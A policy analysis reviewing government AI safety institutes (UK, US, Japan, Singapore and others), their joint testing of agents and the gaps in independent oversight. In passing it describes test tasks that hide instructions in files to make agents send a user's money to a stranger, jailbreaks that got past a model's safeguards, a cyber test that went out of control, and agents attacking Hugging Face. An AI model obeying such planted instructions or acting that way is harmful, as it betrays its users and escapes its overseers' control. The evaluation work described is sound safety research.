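| Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Still working in July 2026, judging by the special access |
| Testing American models before release | Continued in 2025; the NSA now decides which models qualify for the new cyber review |
| Public reports on American models | None since 2024 comparable to those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| Draft guidance on misuse | No final version seems to have appeared, though the mandate still includes guidelines |
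| National security taskforce | Cooperation between agencies remains in the mandate, but the 2026 order set up a separate process for cyber tests |
| International network | Survived under a new name, with the centre as a member |

The clearest loss is public reporting. In November 2024 anyone could read that the US institute had used publicly available jailbreaks to get past an Anthropic model's safeguards. If the centre has found similar weaknesses in the newest American models since the summer of 2026, only the companies and the government know about them.

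## What did the other institutes and the international network deliver?

Outside Britain and the United States, the institutes have mostly produced guidance, testing tools and contributions to joint exercises. None seems to have published a pre-release test of a frontier model, as the British and American institutes did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The international network had published three joint tests by July 2025 and released a guide to evaluation a year later. Its members have not agreed on what governments should do when a test shows a model is dangerous.

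### What institutes were expected to do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is an early account of these bodies' purpose, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It places the British, American and Japanese institutes in a "first wave" of technical government bodies that worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. All three were supposed to do research, develop standards and cooperate with others, and evaluations were central to their work.

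Araujo and colleagues had too little information to tell whether Singapore's institute worked like the first three, and they found no public updates from Canada's. The EU AI Office had a much broader job because it also regulates AI across the European Union. France's evaluation centre gave more weight to innovation, and Araujo and colleagues thought it might start a second wave of institutes with similar priorities.

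By late 2026 Singapore and Canada had both published technical work. The shift towards innovation had also happened, but it extended to the first wave, where Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Evaluation was less central in Japan than the study implied. In March 2026, two years after opening, the Japanese institute was still planning to build its own capacity to test frontier models.

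### Japan's two yearly reports

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 and has reviewed its own work twice, in *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) and *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). These are the closest foreign equivalents to the British reviews, and J-AISI discusses problems more openly in them.

J-AISI's main products in its first year were two guides for companies, one on what to check in an AI system and one on how to test it by attacking it. J-AISI also compared the terms in Japan's AI guidelines with those in the American standards agency's framework, so that a company following one could see how it related to the other. It counted 60 talks and panels in Japan and 14 international activities, such as lectures and training sessions. These counts measure how active the institute was, but not whether any company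 tested a product differently as a result. J-AISI gave no such totals in its second report.

In the second year, J-AISI turned the guides into an open-source software tool, because companies had found it hard to design tests from general advice. It released the tool with test data in September 2025, and about ten companies joined a task force to improve it. More than 30 organisations joined working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and AI certification. J-AISI also published guides on responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer, and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. J-AISI did not report how many companies had used the tool or what they had found with it.

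J-AISI's first report ended with plans that can be checked against its second. It planned to revise its guides, set up working groups led by industry and study how to automate safety checks. It did the first two and released a tool that automates some of the checks. It also planned a new system for sharing information among the bodies involved. A year later it was still complaining that those bodies worked under different information policies, so this plan seems to have failed or fallen behind.

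The complaint reflects the institute's unusual structure. J-AISI called itself a "virtual organization", in which 12 ministries and agencies and five technical bodies take part. It said this structure made it hard to respond quickly, and that limits on civil servants' pay made it hard to recruit. It had described almost the same difficulties a year earlier.

J-AISI's staff also stayed at about 30, including part-timers, between January 2025 and March 2026. For comparison, J-AISI put the British institute at about 200 people and both CAISI and the EU AI Office at about 60. These figures are second-hand, but the one for CAISI is useful because the American government has published so little about its size.

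In December 2025 the Japanese government decided to roughly double the institute's staff immediately. J-AISI's July 2026 overview (J-AISI, 2026) shows a new evaluation and research team but gives no headcount. By then the government had drafted a revision of its six-month-old national AI plan, partly because of the risk of cyber attacks using models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

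Araujo and colleagues described Japan's work on standards as "light-touch", and this still fits most of what J-AISI has published. J-AISI's definition of AI safety is wider than the British institute's current remit, since it covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security.

### Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the EU

The other institutes mostly report on single projects, so it is harder to follow their progress from year to year.

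| Body | Staff or budget | Main published work | Kind of self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 30 staff (March 2026) | Guides and an open-source testing tool | Yearly status reports |
| Singapore | $37 million in start-up funding (2022) | Two joint tests, red-teaming challenges | Project reports |
| South Korea | Not given | Experiments on model size and settings | Part of a joint report |
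| Canada | C$50 million (2024) | Translation and analysis for joint tests, paper on disclosure | Papers and joint reports |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million in start-up funding; about 60 staff, by J-AISI's count | Hacking tests in a joint exercise, besides its work as a regulator | News announcements |

Singapore has been the most active of these in testing. In its first public red-teaming challenge, in late 2024, people from nine Asian countries looked for biased stereotypes in several languages. The 2026 challenge had over 80 participants from 14 countries and focused on leaks of private data, according to *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a report by IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator. Because the two events tested for different problems, comparing them cannot show whether models improved.

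*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) is the best outside assessment of these bodies' technical work. It examines what each of the ten members did in the Network's three published joint tests, and finds that the institutes that led a test also ran the models. Singapore therefore had real control over the tests it led. Other members often supplied translations, tasks or analysis.

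South Korea ran its own experiments within a test that Singapore led. Its researchers varied a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. They also compared small and large versions of several models. The larger versions generally behaved more safely, but one did worse on fraud tasks than its smaller counterpart, perhaps because the AI model judging the answers made mistakes.

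Canada's institute had barely started when Britain announced a partnership with it in May 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute said the agreement would let the two share expertise and second staff to each other. In a 2026 paper, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons.

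The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers over the models it studies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are meant to measure. Elsewhere, similar principles are only advice. The European Commission's account of the third joint test, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), stressed the office's "deep technical expertise". Adan and colleagues were more reserved, using the office as their example of a body that runs tests others have designed.

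### The British and American agreement

The British and American governments signed a memorandum on AI safety in April 2024. According to the text quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), they intended to build a common approach to testing, run "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model" and explore staff exchanges.

The two institutes did more joint testing than this required. They jointly tested two unreleased models in late 2024, although a public model would have been enough, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Ilott and Leung also claimed "several joint testing exercises" by November 2024, but did not say which. The institutes do not seem to have reported any staff exchanges.

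The agreement was weaker as a guarantee of access. It did not stop the White House from asking American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British. This was more a limit of the agreement than a failure of the institutes, since a memorandum between two testing bodies could hardly have bound the president's office.

### The Network's first meeting and joint tests

The governments that met in Seoul in May 2024 wanted their institutes' work to be compatible, but their statement gave no specific goals or mechanisms for this. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out this gap before the Network's first meeting.

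Nine countries and the EU attended that meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024. According to J-AISI, they adopted a mission statement and discussed joint testing, the risks of AI-generated content, and how to assess risks from advanced AI. Joint testing has produced the most visible results.

The first joint test, also in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. Singapore and Japan led the second, published in February 2025, which tested whether models' safeguards worked in languages other than English. It covered ten languages and five kinds of harm, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The third, published in July 2025, tested AI agents and was the largest.

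### How the test of agents worked

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent test in detail. Every member of the Network except the United States took part. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the half on hacking. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan as a leader, but Seah and colleagues do not.

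The fraud and leakage test had four steps:

1. The institutes assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation.
2. They translated the tasks and the agents' simulated tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.
3. Singapore ran the tasks on two unnamed models. Model A was larger and closed, while Model B was smaller and had open weights.
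4. People with knowledge of each language judged whether the agent had passed. Two other AI models judged the same work, so that the researchers could compare their verdicts with the human ones.

Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third kind, the request was ordinary but carried a risk the agent might miss. For example, one of the tweets it was asked to post from a file contained a password.

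| Measure | Range across nine languages | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed by Model A | 33–57% | 46% |
| Tasks passed by Model B | 14–35% | 23% |
| Judge C's disagreement with people | 15–36% | 23% |
| Judge D's disagreement with people | 23–41% | 28% |

Seah and colleagues called these "agent safety rates", but the scores also depended on competence. In one group of harmless tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't use its tools properly or if it refused the request. Agents could not complete about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English, so some of the low scores probably reflect a lack of competence rather than unsafe behaviour.

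The researchers suggested that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, since the best results in the previous exercise reached about 99 per cent. They rightly treated this as tentative, because the models, tasks and languages differed between the two tests.

Differences between languages were also hard to interpret. Overall, agents passed about 40 per cent of the tasks in English, slightly more than in the other languages, but this advantage came from Model A alone. Each model did each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, a score of 40 per cent has a standard error of about four percentage points, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

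### What the test taught about comparing results

Translation caused errors that could easily look like differences in safety. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the contact list that the agent searches, the agent cannot find the person and fails in that language for a reason unrelated to its safeguards. Seah and colleagues recommended that people check machine translations of both tasks and tools.

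Human judges also disagreed about what counted as safe. Some thought sending a patient's details to a doctor was harmless, for instance, while others might have expected the agent to remove the patient's name first. The report recommends settling such cases before the test. The AI judges were usually too lenient. One recognised that an agent had started a harmful task but still classified the result as an "outright refusal".

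In the hacking half of the joint exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same two public benchmarks on two open models, first with the same settings and then changing one setting at a time. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one model became less accurate as its temperature rose, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. Two institutes could therefore rank the models differently just because they chose different temperatures.

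Raising the models' token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that stronger models might benefit more, and its later tests confirmed this. The models ran into faults in their virtual computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could have worked around these faults, but the scores may still understate their abilities.

The exercise was more useful as a test of methods than as a measure of any model's safety, as the organisers intended. It was less successful at building equal capacity among the members. Adan and colleagues noted that Kenya had moved from labelling results in an earlier exercise to designing tasks in this one, but they found no record of Kenya running a model. Without its own computing power and access to models, Kenya might be unable to repeat the test.

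### The Seoul commitments

Ilott and Leung had listed the safety promises of 16 companies as an achievement. In Seoul, those companies agreed that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company was supposed to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level.

METR counted 12 companies with such frameworks in March 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six do not seem to have published a comparable framework by then: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI.

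The Seoul summit probably prompted some of the ten frameworks, because several appeared just before the deadline. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the summit, so it mostly influenced the companies that were following them. Each company also wrote its own thresholds and can revise them.

Governments have made much less progress. The UK institute had been helping to turn the Seoul statement on dangerous capabilities into specific thresholds, but governments do not seem to have agreed on any. They could have adopted some at the Paris summit, but Britain and the United States did not even sign its general declaration.

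The Network's later work shows that governments are still far from agreeing on thresholds. A threshold needs a test, a score that counts as dangerous and a response once a model reaches that score. The Network has written guidance on running certain tests, but left out how to interpret the results. In February 2026 its members were still discussing whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the capability it measures could cause harm. Governments would probably have to settle this before they could agree on a score.

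### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific review that Bengio chairs has been more durable. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Ilott and Leung wrote that the drafting team drew on expertise from 30 countries, the UN and the EU.

There is some evidence that people use it. Peter Kyle cited it in his 2025 letter about the British institute's new name, and Adan and colleagues cite it in support of independent evaluation. These citations show that it has become a common reference for officials and researchers, but not that it changed a decision. J-AISI, a Network member, did not mention it in either of its yearly reports, though both discussed an OECD study of future AI risks.

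### A network without "safety" in its name

The Network met in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers said the change was meant to keep the science of evaluation up to date with AI. They also said that AI adoption, and the economic benefits that would follow, depend on public trust. The UK became the Network's coordinator.

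Beaumont described the new name as a sign of "shared commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven approaches". He also wrote that the UK had helped to launch the Network "two years ago", but it had first met only 13 months earlier. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) instead credits CAISI with founding the Network. J-AISI also attributes the launch to the United States.

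The two governments also described its purpose differently. NIST wrote that CAISI took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British announcement contained nothing similar. The new name may appeal to members partly because they can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on why.

Press reactions were brief. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety", while UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* repeated the official explanation. The new name accurately describes most of the joint work, because all three exercises mainly concerned testing methods. But the Network has since published little on AI-generated content or risk assessment, the other two subjects of its first meeting.

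*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, judged the Network more harshly. It argued that the Network had "frayed" and that its coordinating role was "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. The United States did miss the third exercise, and in November 2026 Adan and colleagues still knew of only three published exercises. However, the United States continued to influence the Network's guidance after it stopped joining the tests. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft advice on automated tests became the main basis for the Network's guide.

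### The Network's work in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the UK institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, give enough detail for others to repeat a test, and consider different languages and cultures. These principles are sensible but general. The UK institute does not follow the repeatability principle for its most sensitive tests, though the members left open how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous capabilities.

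The members produced a more practical result in July, when they met in Seoul and completed their first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It explains to outside evaluators how to choose a benchmark, design a test, get the best performance from a model and find errors. It advises them to always score different models by the same rules, though they may need different prompts to find the best each model can do. It also recommends comparing an AI judge's scores with human ones on a sample of answers.

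The guide covers only automated tests that others have already built. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps people do dangerous things. This omitted work makes up much of the British institute's work on security. The narrow scope is reasonable for a guide aimed at new evaluators, but most of the lessons from the Network's largest exercise are still missing from its formal guidance as a result.

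Three institutes also wrote papers on the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's paper covered disclosure, and Singapore's explained how to test a complete AI product instead of only the model inside it. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision the results could change, and to start with quick tests. The members planned to work next on further guidance, particularly on agents.

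## Who has checked the institutes' claims independently?

As of 6 December 2026, no outside body seems to have evaluated the UK institute as a whole. MPs have questioned its access to models, auditors have checked its department's accounts, and academic reviewers have assessed some of its papers. A few outside writers have judged its overall record, but the most favourable relied largely on information from the institute and the government.

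The official website files the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report under "Independent report", although Hogarth was writing about the body he chaired. The label may reflect that he came from outside the civil service, but it isn't evidence that anyone outside the taskforce checked the contents.

| Form of scrutiny | What it has covered | What it has left out |
|---|---|---|
| Department's annual report | Four-year funding, staff, number of models tested | Yearly spending on the institute, targets for its work |
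| National auditors | The department's accounts | Whether the institute is good value for money |
| Parliamentary committees | Access to models, missing legal powers | Quality of the tests |
| Academic peer review | Individual papers | Confidential tests, choice of priorities |
| Think tanks and essayists | The institute's role and strategy | Its confidential records |
| Press | Disputes over access, incidents | Results over several years |

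### Spending and targets in the department's accounts

In its annual report and accounts for 2025–26, published in July 2026, DSIT gave the institute's funding as £240 million of its research budget for the four years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, or about 0.4 per cent of the research budget.

The institute's spending so far is harder to find. In its financial review, DSIT divided the year's £15.5 billion of spending into 12 areas, and the institute is not one of them. Its costs are presumably in "Other", which came to £600 million, or "Other Science and Research", which came to £441 million. DSIT also listed the £240 million under its goal for economic growth but described the institute's work under a different goal, "technology you can trust", so readers can't match the money to the results.

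DSIT set no public target for the institute in its performance report, though it did for other programmes. For example, it reported that the government had met its target of bringing fast broadband to 85 per cent of premises by the end of 2025. The only indicator for "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who say they recently came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which fell from 68 to 66 per cent between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The quality of the institute's work on biological weapons would not affect that figure.

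Unpublished targets may exist. DSIT agreed a delivery plan for the year internally but did not publish it. It also has a committee that reviews the business cases for new projects worth more than £40 million. If the £240 million counted as a new project, officials presumably had to write down what the money was meant to achieve.

In the annual report, Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, called the institute "the leading government capability in the world" for research on AI safety and security. He wrote that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. He did not compare it with similar bodies abroad or explain how the models were counted.

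The figures probably came from the institute, and repeating them in an official document doesn't make them better evidence. Beaumont had already written "more than 30" in December 2025, and DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update, gave the number as 30 in January. The update also described the institute's workforce as "over 100 technical staff" in one place and "over 100 researchers" in another, which made that figure less clear.

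The access agreements were also less secure than Mian's summary implied. DSIT's ten principal risks at the end of the year did not include losing access to new models. Ten weeks after the annual report came out, Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute. Officials may have been tracking the risk of losing access at a lower level, since a department with a budget of over £15 billion has too many risks to list them all as principal ones.

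### What the auditors have examined

The National Audit Office audits government spending for Parliament. In a financial audit, it checks whether a department's accounts are accurate and whether the department spent its money as Parliament intended. It also does value-for-money studies to judge whether a programme achieved enough to justify its cost.

The institute has had only a financial audit, as part of its department, DSIT. The National Audit Office's *Science and innovation*, a list of the office's work, includes an audit of DSIT from 16 July 2026. Such an audit can confirm that the department recorded its spending properly and spent the money as Parliament intended, but not that the institute's tests are good.

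No value-for-money study of the institute seems to exist. The National Audit Office (2025) published a factual overview of DSIT in December 2025. Its earlier report on AI was about whether the government was ready to use AI in public services, according to its press release (National Audit Office, 2024). The Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines whether public spending is good value, covered much the same subject in 2025, according to Information Security Buzz. We can learn little about the institute from these findings, because it could test AI well even if its department used AI badly.

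The institute's small budget may explain the gap, because auditors have limited time and can save more public money by studying larger programmes. But in November 2026 Burnham quoted the institute's findings to MPs when he called for international rules on AI, so an error in its work could affect much more than £60 million of spending.

### What the committees asked

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee came closest to checking one of the institute's claims. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), it challenged the government over access to unreleased models and, as Rowe reported, asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access. The report appeared on 28 May 2024. Two days later Parliament dissolved for a general election, and the committee ceased to exist and could not press for an answer.

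In early 2024, a House of Lords committee thought the government's focus on AI safety was too narrow and could leave Britain behind, according to Tech Monitor. The committee also wanted stronger governance in DSIT and the regulators to reduce the risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", International Business Times UK reported in *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Regulatory capture happens when officials come to share the interests of the companies they oversee.

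Although the institute is not a regulator, it faces a similar risk of conflicts of interest when it hires from AI companies. In its January update, DSIT listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among its technical staff's former employers. It would be hard to find people who understand frontier models elsewhere, but an outside reviewer would want to know whether these employees own shares in a former employer, test its models or expect to return to it.

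MPs have asked questions like these about another public body, the research agency ARIA. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah objected that ARIA's chair had taken a senior role at Anthropic while keeping his post. She asked what assessment there had been of the conflict of interest. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but did not ask about the institute's staff or the quality of its work.

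The business committee, which Byrne chairs, struggled even to meet the institute. It asked for a meeting in July 2026, and the institute took almost two months to reply, then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He said the meeting was central to gathering evidence for the committee's inquiry.

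The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee approved its report nine weeks later. In the summary, it called the institute's work "invaluable" and said that voluntary cooperation and access to talented people had made it possible. This praise has some value as evidence because the committee's chair had just complained about the institute. But the ten gaps the committee identified were mostly missing laws and powers, and it did not set out to measure how accurate the institute's tests were or what they had cost.

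Written questions from MPs have produced even less. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government had assessed the adequacy of risk modelling for frontier AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied by describing the institute's purpose, according to Parallel Parliament. In April he gave a similar answer to a question about requiring independent safety assessments. The government now routinely answers questions about AI risk by pointing to the institute, which makes it more important to know how well the institute works.

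### Scrutiny in the United States

Members of Congress have examined the American institute mainly through its budget and the bill to establish it in law. The bill's sponsor withdrew his amendments on funding and hiring because nobody yet knew the right numbers. A good audit could have helped to supply them.

By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the US centre had stopped publishing reports. The UK institute still publishes often. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, investigates federal programmes when committees ask it to. It could compare the centre's staff and funding with the tasks the centre has been given, and find out who decided to stop publication.

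Outsiders can check much of the work on Chinese models by CAISI, the American body, because its reports name the models and most of the benchmarks. Testing of new American models is harder to audit. The main cyber tests are now classified and belong to other agencies, so an auditor who looked only at CAISI would miss them.

### Overall judgements from outside

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI and data affect society, criticised the British approach in 2024. It argued that testing models has limited value if the tester lacks legal powers and does not consider how people will use the models. The institute gets its funding from the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, so it does not depend on AI companies for income.

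The point about use is convincing, because the same model might be harmless in a tool that summarises meetings but dangerous in an app that gives medical advice to teenagers. A laboratory test of the model alone would not reveal the difference. The scandal over sexualised images from Grok, which Anneliese Dodds raised in the Commons, shows how a widely available product can cause harm while a government institute is testing frontier models.

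OpenAI and Anthropic fixed flaws that the institute had no power to make them fix, so its tests were useful even without legal powers. But a company that doesn't want to cooperate can ignore the results or refuse to be tested.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has remained critical of the government. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords quoted its view that the government's approach to AI was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", according to a transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). This criticizes the government's policy, and the government's AI safety institute could be doing its job well even if that policy is bad.

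Writing in October 2026 for The House, a magazine about Parliament, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. According to the article's introduction, the institute has kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The article covers the institute's political position and cannot replace an audit of its tests.

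The most favourable verdict came from Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who called the institute "highly effective" in a November 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press. They wrote in a personal capacity, but that doesn't rule out ties to the institute or the companies, so readers have to judge the essay by its evidence.

| Evidence for the favourable verdict | Source they linked to |
|---|---|
| Dozens of vulnerabilities found | DSIT's annual report |
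| Testing tools adopted by non-profits | The institute's own post |
| Technical talent brought into government | Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment |
| Similar bodies set up in ten other countries | Government press release |

Only the source on recruitment comes from outside the institute and the ministries promoting it. The claim about vulnerabilities also matches what Beaumont had written in his own review. Companies and users have separately confirmed parts of the first two claims, so the verdict may well be right. But the essay should not count as additional evidence for those claims, because any mistake in the institute's figures would also appear in the essay.

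Cavanaugh and Camilleri were also more critical than the words "highly effective" suggest. Besides the risk of losing access, they worried that other public bodies and American non-profits were becoming competitors to the institute. They wanted the institute to help British testing firms grow, partly by advising on what the government should require from them, and to do more research on how to verify the behaviour of AI systems and trace the actions of AI agents. They also warned against overstretching its technical staff, for instance by turning the institute into a research funder. It was already running a large grant programme, so an outside review could usefully examine whether that money would have achieved more if spent on testing.

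### What an independent review would need

A reviewer would first need published targets, set before the work began. The institute could promise, for example, to test 80 per cent of the most important new models before release, and to give each developer the findings at least a week before launch. A target for the number of tests alone would reward quick, shallow work, so the institute would also need a target for depth.

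Secrecy is a poor reason for not having such targets. Foreign spies would learn very little from them, and Hogarth published a hiring target in 2024 without apparent harm. The government might need to hide a target about a particular biological threat, but not one about how often the institute sees new models. Fear of embarrassment is probably the real deterrent, because the institute could miss a target through no fault of its own if a company or the White House refused access.

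The second requirement is a log of the access the institute requested and received. For each model, it should record when the institute asked, when the developer agreed, which version the testers received and how many days they had. Suppose the institute asked for 20 models, received 15 before release and had enough time to test 10 of them properly. It could truthfully report that it tested 15 models before release, but a reader would judge that figure differently after learning that the institute could properly test only half of the models it requested.

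Companies have a good reason to keep the name of an unreleased model secret, but that reason mostly disappears at launch. The institute could publish the log once a year and leave out anything still unreleased. If it named companies that had refused requests, it could lose their goodwill. Publishing yearly totals without names would reduce this problem, although there are so few leading developers that readers might guess which ones refused. Or auditors could read the full log in private and publish only the share of requests that companies granted.

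The third requirement is a record of who received each of the institute's important findings, what they changed in response and whether they already knew about the problem. A reviewer would need the last detail to judge whether those changes would have happened without the institute.

Secrecy is a much better objection here, especially for unfixed flaws and results on biology. Ministers also need some advice in private. But the AI Security Institute can disclose a failure without publishing everything about it, as it showed after a cyber test went out of control in July 2026. In its *Incident Report*, the institute explained that it tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. According to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, it also conceded that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner.

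A reviewer with security clearance could read the institute's secret findings without publishing them. Britain already checks its intelligence agencies this way. The National Audit Office audits them, and a special committee of MPs and peers sees classified material about their work. The reviewer could report how many serious flaws the institute found and what share the developers fixed, without revealing the flaws.

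The companies' records would be harder to get. An auditor can demand papers from a government department, but probably not from an American AI developer that shares its models voluntarily. The reviewer would need the developers' permission to see what they changed and whether another tester had found the same flaw first. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish some of this information in 2025, so they might agree to share more in confidence.
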